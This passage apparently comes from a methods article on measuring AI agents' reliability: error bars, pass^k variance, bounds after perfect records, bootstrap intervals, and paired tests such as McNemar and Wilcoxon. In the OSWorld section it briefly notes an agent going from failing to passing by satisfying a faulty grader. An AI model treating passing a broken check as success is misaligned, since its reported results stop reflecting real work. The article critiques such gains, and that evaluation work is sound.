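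To calculate the standard error correctly, the tester treats each task's observed rate as a single data point, takes the standard deviation of the *M* rates, and divides it by √*M*. The result already includes trial noise, so adding a separate term would count that noise twice. In the four-task example, the rates of 100%, 80%, 20% and 0% have a standard deviation of 47.6 points, which gives a standard error of 23.8 points.

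### Predicting the variation between runs

Testers often describe trial noise by running the benchmark a few times and reporting the standard deviation of the totals. The success counts for each task contain much more information. If trials are independent, the standard deviation between runs is √(q/M), and each task provides its own estimate of p(1 − p):

n/(n − 1) × (c/n) × (1 − c/n).

The factor n/(n − 1) corrects for using the observed rate in place of *p*. The mean of these values over all tasks is an unbiased estimate of *q*. In the four-task example, tasks A and D each contribute 0 and tasks B and C each contribute 0.20, so the estimate of *q* is 0.10. The predicted standard deviation between runs is therefore √(0.10/4), or 15.8 points. The five runs scored 50%, 50%, 25%, 75% and 50%, which gives an observed standard deviation of 17.7 points. Dividing the predicted 15.8 by √5 gives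 the standard error of 7 points for the average of five runs.

The benefit is clearest when there are only two runs. GPT-5 mini's two scores in *ComponentBench* were identical, so their standard deviation is zero, but the totals matched by coincidence, as 17.3% of the 278 tasks changed outcome. With two trials, a task contributes 0.5 to the estimate if its outcomes differ and 0 if they agree, so *q* is about 0.087 and the predicted standard deviation between runs is 1.8 points.

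We can check the method against the coding experiments by Bjarnason and colleagues. For DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym, they estimated that 37.4% of the 500 tasks would have mixed results in five trials. Each of these tasks contributes a variance of 0.20 or 0.30, depending on how the five trials split. The predicted standard deviation of the score is therefore between 1.2 and 1.5 points, and the observed standard deviation across their ten runs was 1.5.

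Run totals give an imprecise estimate of run-to-run variation because each run yields only one total, however many tasks it contains. The standard deviation of five totals is typically off by about 35%, and the 95% confidence interval for the true value runs from 0.6 to 2.9 times the observed one. On a benchmark like the one above, an estimate from per-task counts in the same five runs would be off by about 3%.

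The totals are still worth recording because they can reveal trials that are not independent. If a slow model service or a faulty machine affects a whole run, many tasks fail together and the totals vary more than the counts predict. With five runs, a standard deviation more than about 1.5 times the predicted one is unlikely to occur by chance. A tester who sees this should look for a shared cause and shouldn't trust the predicted standard deviation.

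### The variance of pass^k

The unbiased estimate of pass^k for one task is the share of all possible sets of *k* trials that contain no failure. Milletarì and Kundu derive its exact variance:

the sum over r = 1 to k of [C(k,r) × C(n−k, k−r) / C(n,k)] × [p^(2k−r) − p^(2k)].

The formula follows from the overlap between sets. If two sets have no trial in common, their results are independent, so the pair adds nothing to the sum. If they share *r* trials, they contain 2k − r different trials, so both are free of failures with probability p^(2k−r). If the sets were independent, that probability would be p^(2k), and the covariance is the difference between the two. The factor with binomial coefficients is the chance that two sets picked at random share exactly *r* trials.

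Take a task with *p* = 0.8, five trials and *k* = 2. There are ten possible pairs of trials. Two pairs picked at random share one trial with probability 6/10 and are the same pair with probability 1/10. The variance is therefore

0.6 × (0.8³ − 0.8⁴) + 0.1 × (0.8² − 0.8⁴) = 0.0614 + 0.0230 = 0.0845.

Counting every overlapping pair in the five trials gives a standard error of 0.29, around a true value of 0.64. Splitting the trials into two separate pairs and discarding the fifth would give 0.34. Ten independent pairs would give 0.15, but they would take 20 trials.

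Running more than *k* trials reduces the standard error considerably. For pass^8 at *p* = 0.8, where the true value is 17%, the standard error for one task is 37 percentage points with eight trials, 30 with ten and 21 with sixteen.

To get the trial noise in a benchmark's pass^k, a tester adds up the variances of the tasks, takes the square root and divides by *M*. The true *p* is unknown, and substituting c/n for it gives a biased estimate of the variance. If *n* is at least 2k, there is an unbiased alternative for each task:

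[C(c,k)/C(n,k)]² − C(c,2k)/C(n,2k).

On average, the squared estimate exceeds p^(2k) by exactly the variance, and the second term is an unbiased estimate of p^(2k). In the four-task example with *k* = 2, only task B contributes, with a variance of 0.36 − 0.20 = 0.16, so the benchmark's pass^2 of 40% has a standard error of 10 points from trial noise. For a claim about other tasks of the same kind, the tester again divides the standard deviation of the per-task estimates by √*M*, which gives a standard error of 24 points.

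A tester can also calculate an upper limit on trial noise before running any trials. *Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* (2026), a study of language models that generate text by diffusion, finds the value of *p* that maximizes the variance of pass@k and assumes that every task has that value. For 974 programming problems, the resulting 95% margin of error is at most 2.0 points in the study's settings. The study concludes that *n* should be at least two to four times *k*. The same method works for pass^k, because swapping success and failure turns one measure into one minus the other. With five trials and *k* = 2, the largest possible standard error is 0.30/√*M*, or 3 points for 100 tasks. The limit covers only trial noise, so it can't be used to judge whether a benchmark has enough tasks.

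### What a perfect record allows

An agent that succeeds in 20 of 20 trials of a task has an observed rate of 100%, and the usual formula gives a standard error of √(1 × 0 / 20), which is zero. The standard error formula for pass^k also gives zero if the tester substitutes the observed rate for *p*. But an agent that fails one time in ten would have a 12% chance of passing all 20 trials.

A perfect record over *n* trials puts an upper bound on the true failure rate, *f*. The chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − f)ⁿ, and setting this equal to 0.05 gives a 95% upper bound of 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For 20 trials the bound is 13.9%, meaning that any higher failure rate would produce a perfect record less than 5% of the time.

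When *f* is small, the bound is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on failure rate | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 60% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 6% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |

This is a one-sided bound. A standard two-sided 95% interval for 20 successes in 20 trials allows failure rates up to 17%, because it splits the 5% error probability between the two directions. By the one-sided calculation, an agent that fails all 20 trials could still have a success rate as high as 14%.

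Establishing high reliability therefore takes many trials. To show at 95% confidence that an agent meets the 99.2% standard from the weekly-report example, a tester would need about 373 successes in a row. After 20 successes in 20 trials, the lower bound on the chance of another 20 in a row is only 5%.

Adding up the trials of several tasks with perfect records gives a stronger bound, but only if the tester chose the tasks before seeing the results. In the earlier example of 100 tasks, each with a 95% success probability, about 36 have perfect records after 20 trials, for a total of 720 successes. Because the tester picked out the tasks where the agent was lucky, applying the 3/*n* rule to those successes would put the average failure rate below 0.42%, although it is really 5%. The 241 tasks that Claude Opus 5 completed every time in Li and colleagues' benchmark have the same problem, and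 only fresh trials of those tasks could show how reliable the agent is on them.

A zero for an individual task does less harm in the average over a benchmark, because the estimate of *q* is unbiased. A zero is misleading mainly in claims about a single task, or about a benchmark where the agent never failed.

### Clustered errors and the bootstrap

When a model answers each question several times, Miller recommends averaging its scores on each question and calculating the standard error from those averages. With hundreds of questions, an interval of 1.96 standard errors on either side of the overall score is then accurate enough. He also covers questions that come in related groups, such as several about one passage. A model that misunderstands the passage may get them all wrong, so they provide less information than the same number of unrelated questions. Clustered standard errors account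 for this by adding the covariances within each group.

On real results from Anthropic's models, clustering roughly tripled the standard error on the reading test DROP, from 0.44 to 1.34, but changed it by only 10% on another reading test, RACE-H. *evalci* (2026), a software library for these calculations, cites Miller for the claim that repeated sampling of the same item can make errors more than three times larger. His factor of three comes from related questions, not repeated samples. Repeated trials can produce a similar factor, as they did in the simulation with 20 tasks, but its size depends on the ICC and the number of trials.

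If each task is a group and its trials are the members, the clustered formula gives practically the same answer as the standard deviation of the task rates. The formula is more useful when tasks are related, for example because several involve the same website or code project. The groups should then be the websites or projects, each containing all the trials of all its tasks. The formula works poorly with few groups. For example, the 507 tasks used by Li and colleagues belong to five business domains, which are too few for a dependable estimate of how much domains differ.

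The bootstrap replaces the formula with simulation. The tester draws *M* tasks at random from the benchmark, allowing repeats and keeping all *n* outcomes of each task together, then recalculates the score. After thousands of repetitions, the tester uses the middle 95% of the scores as the interval. Miller considers this unnecessary for a simple average, but it is convenient for pass^k, the ICC and other measures with awkward formulas, and for tasks with different numbers of trials. A LessWrong post, *terminal bench leaderboard rankings luck or skill*, used the bootstrap on the Terminal-Bench leaderboard, where the number of trials per task varies widely. It gave every task equal weight and found that the top two agents were statistically tied.

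A bootstrap gives incorrect error bars if the tester resamples the wrong unit. Drawing trials from the whole data set repeats the pooling mistake. Drawing tasks and then redrawing trials within each task counts trial noise twice. For a claim about the benchmark alone, the tester should keep the tasks fixed and redraw only the trials, but with two trials per task this gives half the correct variance. Redrawing trials also inflates pass^k, because the same successful trial can appear twice in a set, as in the plug-in estimate.

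### Intervals for small benchmarks

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, argue that testers should not use the normal approximation on benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred questions. They simulated 80,000 sets of results, each with 3 to 100 questions and a known success rate, and checked how often different intervals contained the true rate. With 100 questions and one answer to each, the 95% interval from the normal approximation contained the true rate 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals also contained it less often than they should.

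They recommend two alternatives for simple pass-or-fail data. The Wilson interval contains every success rate that is compatible with the result, given the variation expected at that rate. To compute a Bayesian interval, the tester starts with a prior, a distribution describing their beliefs before seeing any data, and updates it with the results. The table compares both with the normal approximation and the exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) interval for 20 trials of one task.

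| Method | 18 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 77% to 103% | 100% to 100% |
| Wilson | 70% to 97% | 84% to 100% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 68% to 99% | 83% to 100% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 70% to 97% | 84% to 99.9% |

The normal approximation gives an upper limit above 100% in one case and an interval of zero width in the other. The choice among the other three methods hardly matters. Bowyer and colleagues consider Clopper–Pearson too wide in practice, but it guarantees at least 95% coverage, which may justify an extra point or two at each end if a failure would be serious. None of these methods is suitable for pooled trials from different tasks. With 100 tasks, a drop in coverage from 95% to 92.5% is a much smaller problem than pooling, which reduced coverage to about 53% in the simulation above.

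Grouped data need a two-level model. Bowyer and colleagues tested one in which each group of questions has its own success probability, drawn from a distribution around the overall average. On small data sets, the Bayesian interval from this model achieved its stated coverage, but ordinary and clustered normal intervals did not. They designed the model for related questions, but repeated trials grouped by task have exactly the same structure. Their prior for the parameter that determines the ICC implies a median ICC of 0.59, well within the range that Mustahsan and colleagues measured for agents.

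The Bayesian method did well partly because the simulation drew its true values from the same prior that the method used. In experiments with other distributions, the Bayesian intervals still generally did at least as well as the normal ones. For a benchmark with a few dozen tasks and several trials of each, the Bayesian method is probably the best available.

### A Bayesian estimate for the benchmark's own tasks

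Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Pass@k*, propose a simpler Bayesian calculation that covers trial noise only. It gives each task its own uniform prior, so before the trials every success probability from 0 to 1 is equally plausible. After *c* successes in *n* trials, the estimate for the task is (c + 1)/(n + 2), as if the agent had made two extra attempts and succeeded in one. Its variance is

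(c + 1)(n − c + 1) / [(n + 2)²(n + 3)],

which is never zero, even after a perfect record. The benchmark's score is the mean of the task estimates, and its standard error is the square root of the summed variances divided by *M*. For the four-task example, this gives 50% with a standard error of 7.1 points, the same as the calculation from counts.

The agreement is worse when the average is far from 50%, because the two imaginary attempts move every task's estimate towards 50%. Suppose an agent always succeeds on 450 of 500 tasks and always fails on the other 50, with five trials of each. Its true and observed averages are both 90%, but the Bayesian estimate is 78.6%, with a standard error of only 0.6 points. Under the uniform prior, tasks with very high or very low success probabilities are rare, but many agents have a large number of both.

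Hariri and colleagues point out that their Bayesian estimate always ranks agents in the same order as the plain average, and that multiplying its standard error by (n + 2)/n gives a standard error for the plain average. In this example, the tester would report 90% with a standard error of 0.8 points. This is a reasonable way to avoid an error bar of zero, but the tester should report the plain average rather than the Bayesian estimate.

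They also suggest using an earlier version's results as the prior for a new version. In their simulations, using up to four earlier trials per question improved the ranking of the new versions when these had few trials of their own. Using eight or sixteen made the ranking worse once more data were available. This prior is poorly suited to testing whether the new version is more robust, because it pulls the estimate towards the old version and can hide the change.

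The paper mainly argues that testers should replace pass@k with this estimate because it produces stable rankings from fewer trials. On four mathematics competitions, rankings by average success stabilised faster than rankings by pass@k or pass^k. But Hariri and colleagues judged every measure by how soon it matched the ranking by average success over 80 trials, which favours the average. Two agents can rank in a different order on repeated success than on average success however many trials a tester runs, as GPT-5.4 and GPT-6 Astra did in Li and colleagues' results. When pass^k rankings stabilise slowly, testers have reason to run more trials or choose a smaller *k*, but average success can't replace pass^k.

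## Comparing two agents on the same tasks

Overlapping error bars are a poor guide to whether one agent is better than another when both attempted the same tasks. Suppose two agents score 58% and 76% on a benchmark, with standard errors of 14 and 12 points. The error bars overlap, but much of each one reflects the chance that the benchmark happened to contain easy or hard tasks, and an easier set would have raised both scores. A paired comparison uses the difference between the agents on each task, so task difficulty that affects both agents equally cancels out.

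### The variance of a paired difference

Those two scores come from a hypothetical example in which an old and a new version of an agent each attempt ten tasks, with five tries per task. The table gives the number of successes.

| Task | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 29 of 50 |
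| New version | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 38 of 50 |
| Difference | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 | +1 | +2 | +4 | +3 | +1 | 0 | +9 |

The new version's success rate is 18 percentage points higher. If the two versions had attempted different tasks, the variances of their scores would add, and the standard error of the difference would be 18.2 points. Because they attempted the same tasks, the tester converts the difference in successes on each task to a change in success rate (+4 successes in five trials is +80 points), then divides the standard deviation of the ten changes, 34.6 points, by √10. This reduces the standard error to 10.9 points.

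For agents A and B, let *w* be the variance across tasks of the difference between their success probabilities, and let q_A and q_B be their trial noise, the averages of *p*(1 − *p*). Then

variance of the difference in scores = w/M + (q_A + q_B)/(Mn), where w = v_A + v_B − 2 cov(p_A, p_B).

The covariance measures how much the two agents tend to do well on the same tasks. The larger it is, the smaller *w* becomes. Pairing doesn't reduce the trial noise, because chance variation is independent between the two agents' trials.

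In the example, the success counts give estimates of 0.09 for q_A and 0.07 for q_B, so trial noise alone contributes a standard error of 5.7 points. The new version's lead on these ten tasks is more than three times that, so it is very unlikely to be luck. For conclusions about other tasks of the same kind, the relevant standard error is the full 10.9 points. The lead is only 1.6 times that, and the p-value is 0.13 (using the t distribution, which allows for having only ten tasks). The conclusion therefore depends on whether the tester wants to compare the agents on the fixed benchmark or on the wider population of tasks, two goals that Milletarì and Kundu distinguish.

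Results have to be paired by task. The third trial of the old version shares only the task with the third trial of the new one, so the tester should combine each task's trials before taking the difference. *AgentRewind* (2026), which tests a method for recoverable execution in long tasks, pairs its agents this way on 82 tasks. It warns that pairing individual runs, which repeats the pooling mistake, makes a test produce false positives too often. In the ten-task example, treating the 50 pairs of trials as independent would give a standard error of about 7 points and make an inconclusive result for the wider population appear significant.

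### How much pairing and repetition help in practice

In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025), Sida Wang, a researcher at Meta, measured these quantities for more than 100,000 pairs of models. Wang applied the paired comparison to every pair with results on the same benchmark and plotted the standard error of each difference against the models' accuracy. The plots leave out pairs that differ by more than five standard errors, since it is already clear which of those models is better. Where several answers to each question were available, Wang also separated the trial noise from the task noise.

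The standard errors turned out to be predictable. With one trial per task, the paired standard error was usually close to

√(m(1 − m)/M),

which is the ordinary standard error of a single score *m*. An unpaired comparison of two similar scores would be √2 times as large. The rule lets a reader judge a published result without the per-task data. For two agents that each succeed on about half of 500 tasks, it gives a standard error of 2.2 points, so a lead based on one run each has to reach about 4.4 points to be significant.

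Wang explains the rule with a simple model in which two agents have the same success probability on any given task, and these probabilities follow a Beta(*m*, 1 − *m*) distribution across tasks. The distribution is U-shaped, so there are many tasks that the agents nearly always or nearly never solve. Each agent's trial noise then averages *m*(1 − *m*)/2, which adds up to *m*(1 − *m*) for the two agents. The model implies an intraclass correlation of exactly 0.5. Agents with more consistent results than this have less trial noise, so the rule may overstate their error.

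The coding experiments of Bjarnason and colleagues allow a rough check of the rule, because two runs of one unchanged agent are a pair with no task noise. DeepSWE-preview's scores in R2E-Gym had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, so the difference between two runs would have a standard deviation of 2.1, as the rule predicts. For Devstral-2 in nano-agent, which was steadier, the difference would have a standard deviation of 1.6, below the predicted 2.2. Wang also found exceptions to the rule. On multiple-choice tests where models score near chance, the noise is closer to that of two independent guessers. Two coding systems on SWE-bench Verified did not follow the trend because one applied a fixed filter to the other's output instead of making a new attempt.

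Wang also finds that paired trial noise is usually larger than paired task noise. Models with similar overall scores tend to succeed on the same questions, perhaps because developers train them on similar data with similar methods. This makes *w* small, so most of the remaining error comes from chance variation between trials, which repetition can reduce. On MATH500, the standard error from task noise was typically less than half that from trial noise. Which noise is larger depends on the sampling temperature. On the code-reasoning test CRUXEval, it was trial noise at a temperature of 0.8 and task noise at 0.2, although the total hardly changed.

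Wang illustrates the combined benefit with HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, for two models that solve about half of them.

| Comparison | Standard error of the difference | Observed difference needed for p < 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one trial | 6 points | 11 points |
| Unpaired, averaged over trials | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, one trial | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, averaged over trials | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

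Pairing or averaging alone gives a modest improvement, because averaging without pairing leaves all the task noise and pairing single runs leaves all the trial noise. Doing both removes most of each. The last column gives the observed difference needed to pass, so a model whose true lead is exactly 11 points would pass the unpaired test only about half the time.

A second example compares two training runs, A and B, that start from the same checkpoint (a saved state of the model) and then diverge. B scored higher on SWE-bench Verified at every later step. In an unpaired analysis, this lead could be explained by chance, since A beat B on many resampled sets of 500 tasks. A paired analysis with one trial per task gave a z-score (the difference divided by its standard error) of 1.7 and a p-value of about 0.09. When Wang averaged each task's result over five consecutive checkpoints, the z-score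 rose to 3.5 and the p-value fell below 0.001.

The size of this increase makes sense because the standard error from task noise was only about a sixth of that from trial noise. Averaging five results should therefore reduce the total standard error by a factor of 2.1 and raise a z-score of 1.7 to about 3.6. With 36 trials per task, the standard error would fall to about a quarter of its single-trial value. But the five checkpoints are slightly different agents, so the result describes the average lead over a stretch of training. It also comes from only one training run for each method.

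There is less evidence for agents than one might expect from the number of model pairs. The public SWE-bench results contain one attempt per task, so Wang could plot only their total noise. The SWE-bench comparison that separates the two kinds of noise uses two closely related agents, for which *w* should be unusually small. Agents with different models and harnesses may succeed on quite different tasks. In the ten-task example, *w* is 0.09 and the trial noise in a single run is 0.16, which fits Wang's pattern. With five trials per task, however, the trial noise falls to 0.03. Unlimited trials would reduce the standard error only from 10.9 to 9.4 points, so adding tasks would help more.

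To estimate *w*, a tester must subtract the trial noise from the variance of the observed differences, as with the intraclass correlation. Without this correction, Wang's estimates from five answers per question were typically wrong by 70%, even with 2,000 questions.

### When a better average is not a better agent

Wang recommends averaging for controlled experiments, such as a change to a model's architecture, but gives three cases where a higher average can mislead.

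Suppose model A has a 60% chance of answering each question correctly and model B has a 90% chance. If each model answers many times and submits its most common answer, both will get nearly everything right, and B's 30-point lead disappears. Now suppose A has a 10% chance on each question, while B always succeeds on half the questions and always fails on the rest. B's average is 50% and A's is only 10%. But with a reliable way to check answers, A can retry until it has solved every question, while B will still solve only half.

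Both cases depend on comparing or checking several attempts before using one, which an agent working in a live database usually can't do. Without such a check, B is the better choice in the second case too, including for anyone who needs repeated success.

In the last case, the difference between the agents is real but small. If A succeeds 60% of the time on every question and B 61%, enough trials will make the difference statistically significant, although with one run of each agent on 100 questions, the standard error of the difference would be about 7 points. The tester has to decide separately how large a difference would matter.

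### The paired mean and the task bootstrap

The paired mean difference with its standard error is the natural choice when the claim is about average success and there are at least a few dozen tasks. It gives the size of the difference in points and a range for it. The same calculation works for pass^k if the tester computes the unbiased estimate of pass^k for each agent on each task and then takes the differences. In the ten-task example, pass^2 rises from 49% to 69%, and the standard error of that 20-point gain is 15 points.

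The task bootstrap also works for differences between agents, even when the measure has an awkward formula. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory-Level Speculation with Semantic Verification for Tool-Using Agents*, used it to test a system in which a small model drafts an agent's steps and a large model reviews them before anything changes the database. They ran both the system and the large model alone three times on each of the 50 airline and 114 retail tasks of τ²-bench, a later version of τ-bench. To get a 95% interval for the difference, they resampled the tasks 10,000 times, keeping all three trials of both systems for each task drawn.

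On airline tasks the difference was 0.0 points, with an interval from −5.3 to +5.3. On retail tasks it was −0.9, with an interval from −4.7 to +2.9. The study's claim that the combination comes within one point of the large model is true of the observed averages, but the intervals are too wide to support that much precision. The small model alone scored 6 points below the large one on airline tasks, so the combination may have recovered almost none of that gap. To claim that two agents perform equally well, a tester should decide in advance how large a loss is acceptable and check that the interval rules out any larger loss.

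Keeping each task's trials together for both agents is essential. If the tester drew a separate set of tasks for each agent, the shared difficulty would no longer cancel and the interval would be as wide as an unpaired one. The bootstrap also can't make up for a shortage of tasks. In the ten-task example, it gives a standard error of 10.4 points, which is slightly lower than the usual formula's result, while a cautious estimate would be slightly higher.

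### McNemar's test on tasks solved every time

McNemar's test compares two agents on a yes-or-no outcome for each task. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues use "succeeded in every trial" as the outcome. Let *b* be the number of tasks that only the new agent solves every time, and *c′* the number that only the old agent does. If nothing has changed, a task is as likely to move in one direction as the other, so *b* and *c′* should be similar. The test statistic is

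(b − c′)² / (b + c′),

and a value above 3.84 corresponds to a p-value below 0.05. When few tasks change, an exact version uses the probability of getting such an uneven split from coin flips. In the ten-task example, tasks 5, 6 and 7 become fully reliable and task 4 stops being so. A split of three to one or worse happens in 62.5% of sets of four coin flips, so the result is no evidence of a change.

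This test suits a user who counts anything short of a perfect record as a failure. It does not count any other change, such as task 8's rise from one success to four. Its result, like that of pass^k, depends on the number of trials.

Wang shows algebraically that, with a single trial per task, McNemar's test, the paired mean and the bootstrap give almost the same answer. For example, *GameEngineBench* (2026) tests coding agents working in a game engine. Of its 110 tasks, Claude Fable 5 solved 21 that GPT-5.5 did not, and GPT-5.5 solved 8 that Fable did not. The paired mean gives a z-score of 2.5, and the square root of McNemar's statistic is 2.4.

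McNemar's test on one run per agent allows for both variation between tasks and variation between runs, because each outcome already includes the luck of that run. It can't separate the two or measure repeated success. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) uses the test this way but describes its tests as covering variation over tasks and not over repeated runs, which understates what they cover.

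### The Wilcoxon test on success counts

The Wilcoxon signed-rank test uses the full success counts. The tester takes the change in successes on each task, discards the tasks with no change, and ranks the rest by the size of the change, ignoring its direction. Changes of equal size each get the average of their ranks. If the agent hasn't changed, the rises and falls should have similar rank totals.

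Six tasks change in the ten-task example. Two change by one success and share rank 1.5, two change by two successes and share rank 3.5, and the changes of three and four successes get ranks 5 and 6. The ranks of the rises total 17.5, and the single fall has rank 3.5. Random signs would produce an imbalance at least this large in 12 of 64 cases, so the p-value is 0.19.

The test can detect gradual improvement that never reaches a perfect record, and a single very large change can't dominate it. But ranks don't correspond to the average or to pass^k. If eight tasks each gain one success and two tasks each lose five, the agent has two fewer successes in total, yet the gains have the larger rank total (36 against 19). A tester should therefore report the average change next to the Wilcoxon result. The test is most useful as a second check on small or lopsided data sets, where the paired mean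 is less dependable.

### Clearer instructions on OSWorld

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues applied both tests to their experiment with rewritten instructions for 361 desktop tasks. GPT-5 rewrote each instruction to include what the grader checked. People corrected 25 of the rewrites, 20 that had made the task impossible and 5 that had made it trivial. Each model attempted every task three times with each wording. An asterisk marks a p-value below 0.05.

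| Model | Average success | Success in all three trials | Net tasks gained (McNemar) | Mean change in successes out of three (Wilcoxon) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 57.6% → 68.1% | 45.4% → 57.6% | +48* | +0.327* |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.2% → 73.1% | 61.2% → 67.3% | +22* | +0.089 |
| Kimi | 50.8% → 55.5% | 35.7% → 38.2% | +9 | +0.141* |

Claude's improvement passed only McNemar's test and Kimi's passed only the Wilcoxon test because their gains were distributed differently across tasks. Claude gained about 32 successes over all its trials and a net 22 perfect records, so many of its gains completed a record that was already nearly perfect. Kimi gained about 51 successes but only 9 perfect records, so most of its improvement was on tasks it still failed some of the time. A user who needs three successes out of three benefits more from Claude's improvement, even though it added fewer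 successes overall.

Neither test shows what caused a gain. In one task, the agent had to add the AI researcher Yann LeCun to a spreadsheet using his Google Scholar profile. The rewritten instruction specified the profile, the columns and which figures to copy, and the success rate rose from 0% to 100%. This is the effect the researchers wanted to measure. In another task, the user asked for the addresses of five self-service machines in Shenzhen, but a faulty grader accepted only three. The rewritten instruction asked for three addresses, and the agent went from passing none of its three trials to passing all of them. Both tasks count equally as gains, although the second shows only that the agent could satisfy a faulty grader.

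### What a net change leaves out

The published table gives only the difference between tasks gained and tasks lost. A net gain of 20 tasks could mean 20 gained and none lost, or 62 gained and 42 lost. McNemar's statistic for a net change of 20 is 400 divided by the number of tasks that changed, so the result is significant only if at most 104 tasks changed. The exact test is a little stricter.

Large net changes don't have this problem. With 361 tasks, a net change of 38 or more is significant however many tasks moved each way. GPT-5's net gain of 48 is above that threshold, so it is significant even without the missing numbers, and so is the gain of 44 implied by the published success rates. For Claude's 22, the reader has to rely on the asterisk. *GameEngineBench* avoids the problem by reporting how many tasks moved each way for every pair of agents. Those counts also matter to users,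 since someone who depends on one of the 42 lost tasks doesn't benefit from the other 62.

### Two tests and many comparisons

The captions in Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues' tables define an asterisk as significance "under either test". If each test has a 5% false-alarm rate, a reader who accepts a result when either column has an asterisk faces a combined rate between 5% and 10%. The combined rate would be close to 10% if the tests rarely gave false alarms together, but they use the same trials, so the true figure is probably somewhere in between. Six of the study's 24 comparisons pass only one test, so whether they count as significant depends on whether the reader requires one test or both. These six include the results for Claude and Kimi above, and Claude's gain of 20 tasks when it could retry after being told only that it had failed.

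The number of comparisons is a bigger concern. Without correction, 24 comparisons at the 5% level would produce 1.2 false alarms on average even if none of the changes had any effect. The Holm correction deals with this by ordering the p-values from smallest to largest. With 24 tests, the smallest has to be below 0.05/24, the next below 0.05/23, and so on. Once one fails, neither it nor any larger p-value counts as significant. In *GameEngineBench*, the p-value for Fable's 21 to 8 lead over GPT-5.5 was 0.024 before correction and 0.482 after correction for all 55 pairs of agents. *GameEngineBench* calls the pair a tie, but "not shown to differ" would be more accurate, since an 11.8-point lead doesn't show that the two agents are equal.

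The correction makes differences harder to detect on small benchmarks. In the planning study's main setting, with 40 paired tasks and 20 comparisons, a difference was calculated to need at least 25 percentage points to survive the correction. That minimum applies when one agent solves ten tasks that the other fails and fails none that the other solves. If it does fail a few of those, it needs a larger lead. Testers can detect smaller differences if they name one or two main comparisons in advance and treat the rest as exploratory.

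### When the average and pass^k disagree

Li and colleagues tested models on 507 business tasks, running each task 20 times. GPT-5.4 had a higher average success rate than GPT-6 Astra (65.4% to 58.3%), but Astra solved 231 tasks in all 20 trials, compared with 128 for GPT-5.4.

GPT-5.4 succeeds more often on this benchmark, and Astra has more tasks on which it rarely or never fails. Both differences are too large to be explained by trial noise. With 20 trials per task, trial noise contributes a standard error of at most 0.7 points to the 7-point gap in averages. The 103-task gap in perfect records would be significant even if the two models had no perfect task in common. In that case, 359 tasks would have a perfect record from only one model, and the square root of McNemar's statistic would still be 5.4.

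Small reversals don't support that interpretation. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues altered the desktops that Kimi used, its average rose by 0.8 points while its pass^3 fell by 0.2 points, or one task out of 361.

A tester who computes both measures and then reports the favourable one could declare either GPT-5.4 or Astra the winner. To prevent this, the tester should choose the primary measure before running any trials, based on how people will use the agent: average success for one-off requests, pass^k for tasks that must succeed every time, and pass@k when someone can check results and retry. The plan should also state the value of *k*, the number of trials, the statistical test and the comparisons that count. Suitable tests are a paired comparison of means for average success, McNemar's test for perfect records, and a task bootstrap for pass^k when *k* is smaller than *n*.

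To claim that a new agent is more robust, a tester usually has to show that pass^k has risen and that average success has not fallen by more than a stated amount. Requiring both tests to pass doesn't raise the false-alarm rate, as accepting either one would, but it makes a real improvement harder to establish, so the tester will need more data.

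## Telling removed failures from moved ones

An agent can get worse at some tasks even if its pass^k rises and its average doesn't fall. To check for this, a developer can list the tasks the agent newly solves after training and those it newly fails. But each list will include some tasks by chance, because an unchanged agent's results also differ between two sets of trials.

### Two lists from an unchanged agent

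Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of success on each of 100 tasks and attempts each one three times. It will have a perfect record on about 73 tasks (0.9³ = 0.729). If the tester repeats the experiment, about 20 tasks will go from a perfect record to an imperfect one, and about 20 will go the other way (each task has a 0.729 × 0.271 = 0.198 chance of each change). A developer who had trained the agent between the two experiments might report 20 tasks fixed and 20 broken even though the training had no effect.

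The lists grow as the agent becomes more erratic. If each trial succeeds with probability *p* = 0.5, the success counts in two sets of three trials differ on 69% of tasks. With *p* = 0.99, only about three tasks in 100 drop from three successes to fewer, and about three rise to three successes.

When nothing has changed, losses and gains are about equally common. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, use this to test whether compressing a model has harmed it. They criticise earlier work that treated flipped answers as damage, because answers often flip even when the model is unchanged. Their one-sided McNemar's test checks whether losses make up significantly more than half of the flips. It can detect a net loss but not moved failures, since 50 real losses and 50 real gains also give an even split.

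*Change2Task* (2026) found such a split when coding agents attempted two matched versions of 200 tasks. Across 2,400 pairs of outcomes, agents succeeded on only the original version 133 times and on only the rebuilt version 135 times. These counts rule out a large net difference, but they can't show that each task was equally hard in both versions.

### The same-agent comparison

The most direct way to learn how many changes chance produces is to run two sets of trials with the old agent and compare them, using the same tasks, number of trials and rule for counting a change as in the comparison between the old agent and the new. Only changes beyond this baseline are evidence that the training had an effect.

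Renor (2026), in *One Run Is Not Enough*, tested whether a small coding agent does better when its software reminds it of its last finding after shortening the conversation. The agent solved 25 of 48 tasks without the reminder and 29 with it, gaining five tasks and losing one. But when Renor ran the agent without the reminder a second time, it solved 28, gaining six tasks and losing three, so rerunning the agent raised the score about as much as adding the reminder did. On another 50 tasks, the agent solved 23 without the reminder and 18 with it.

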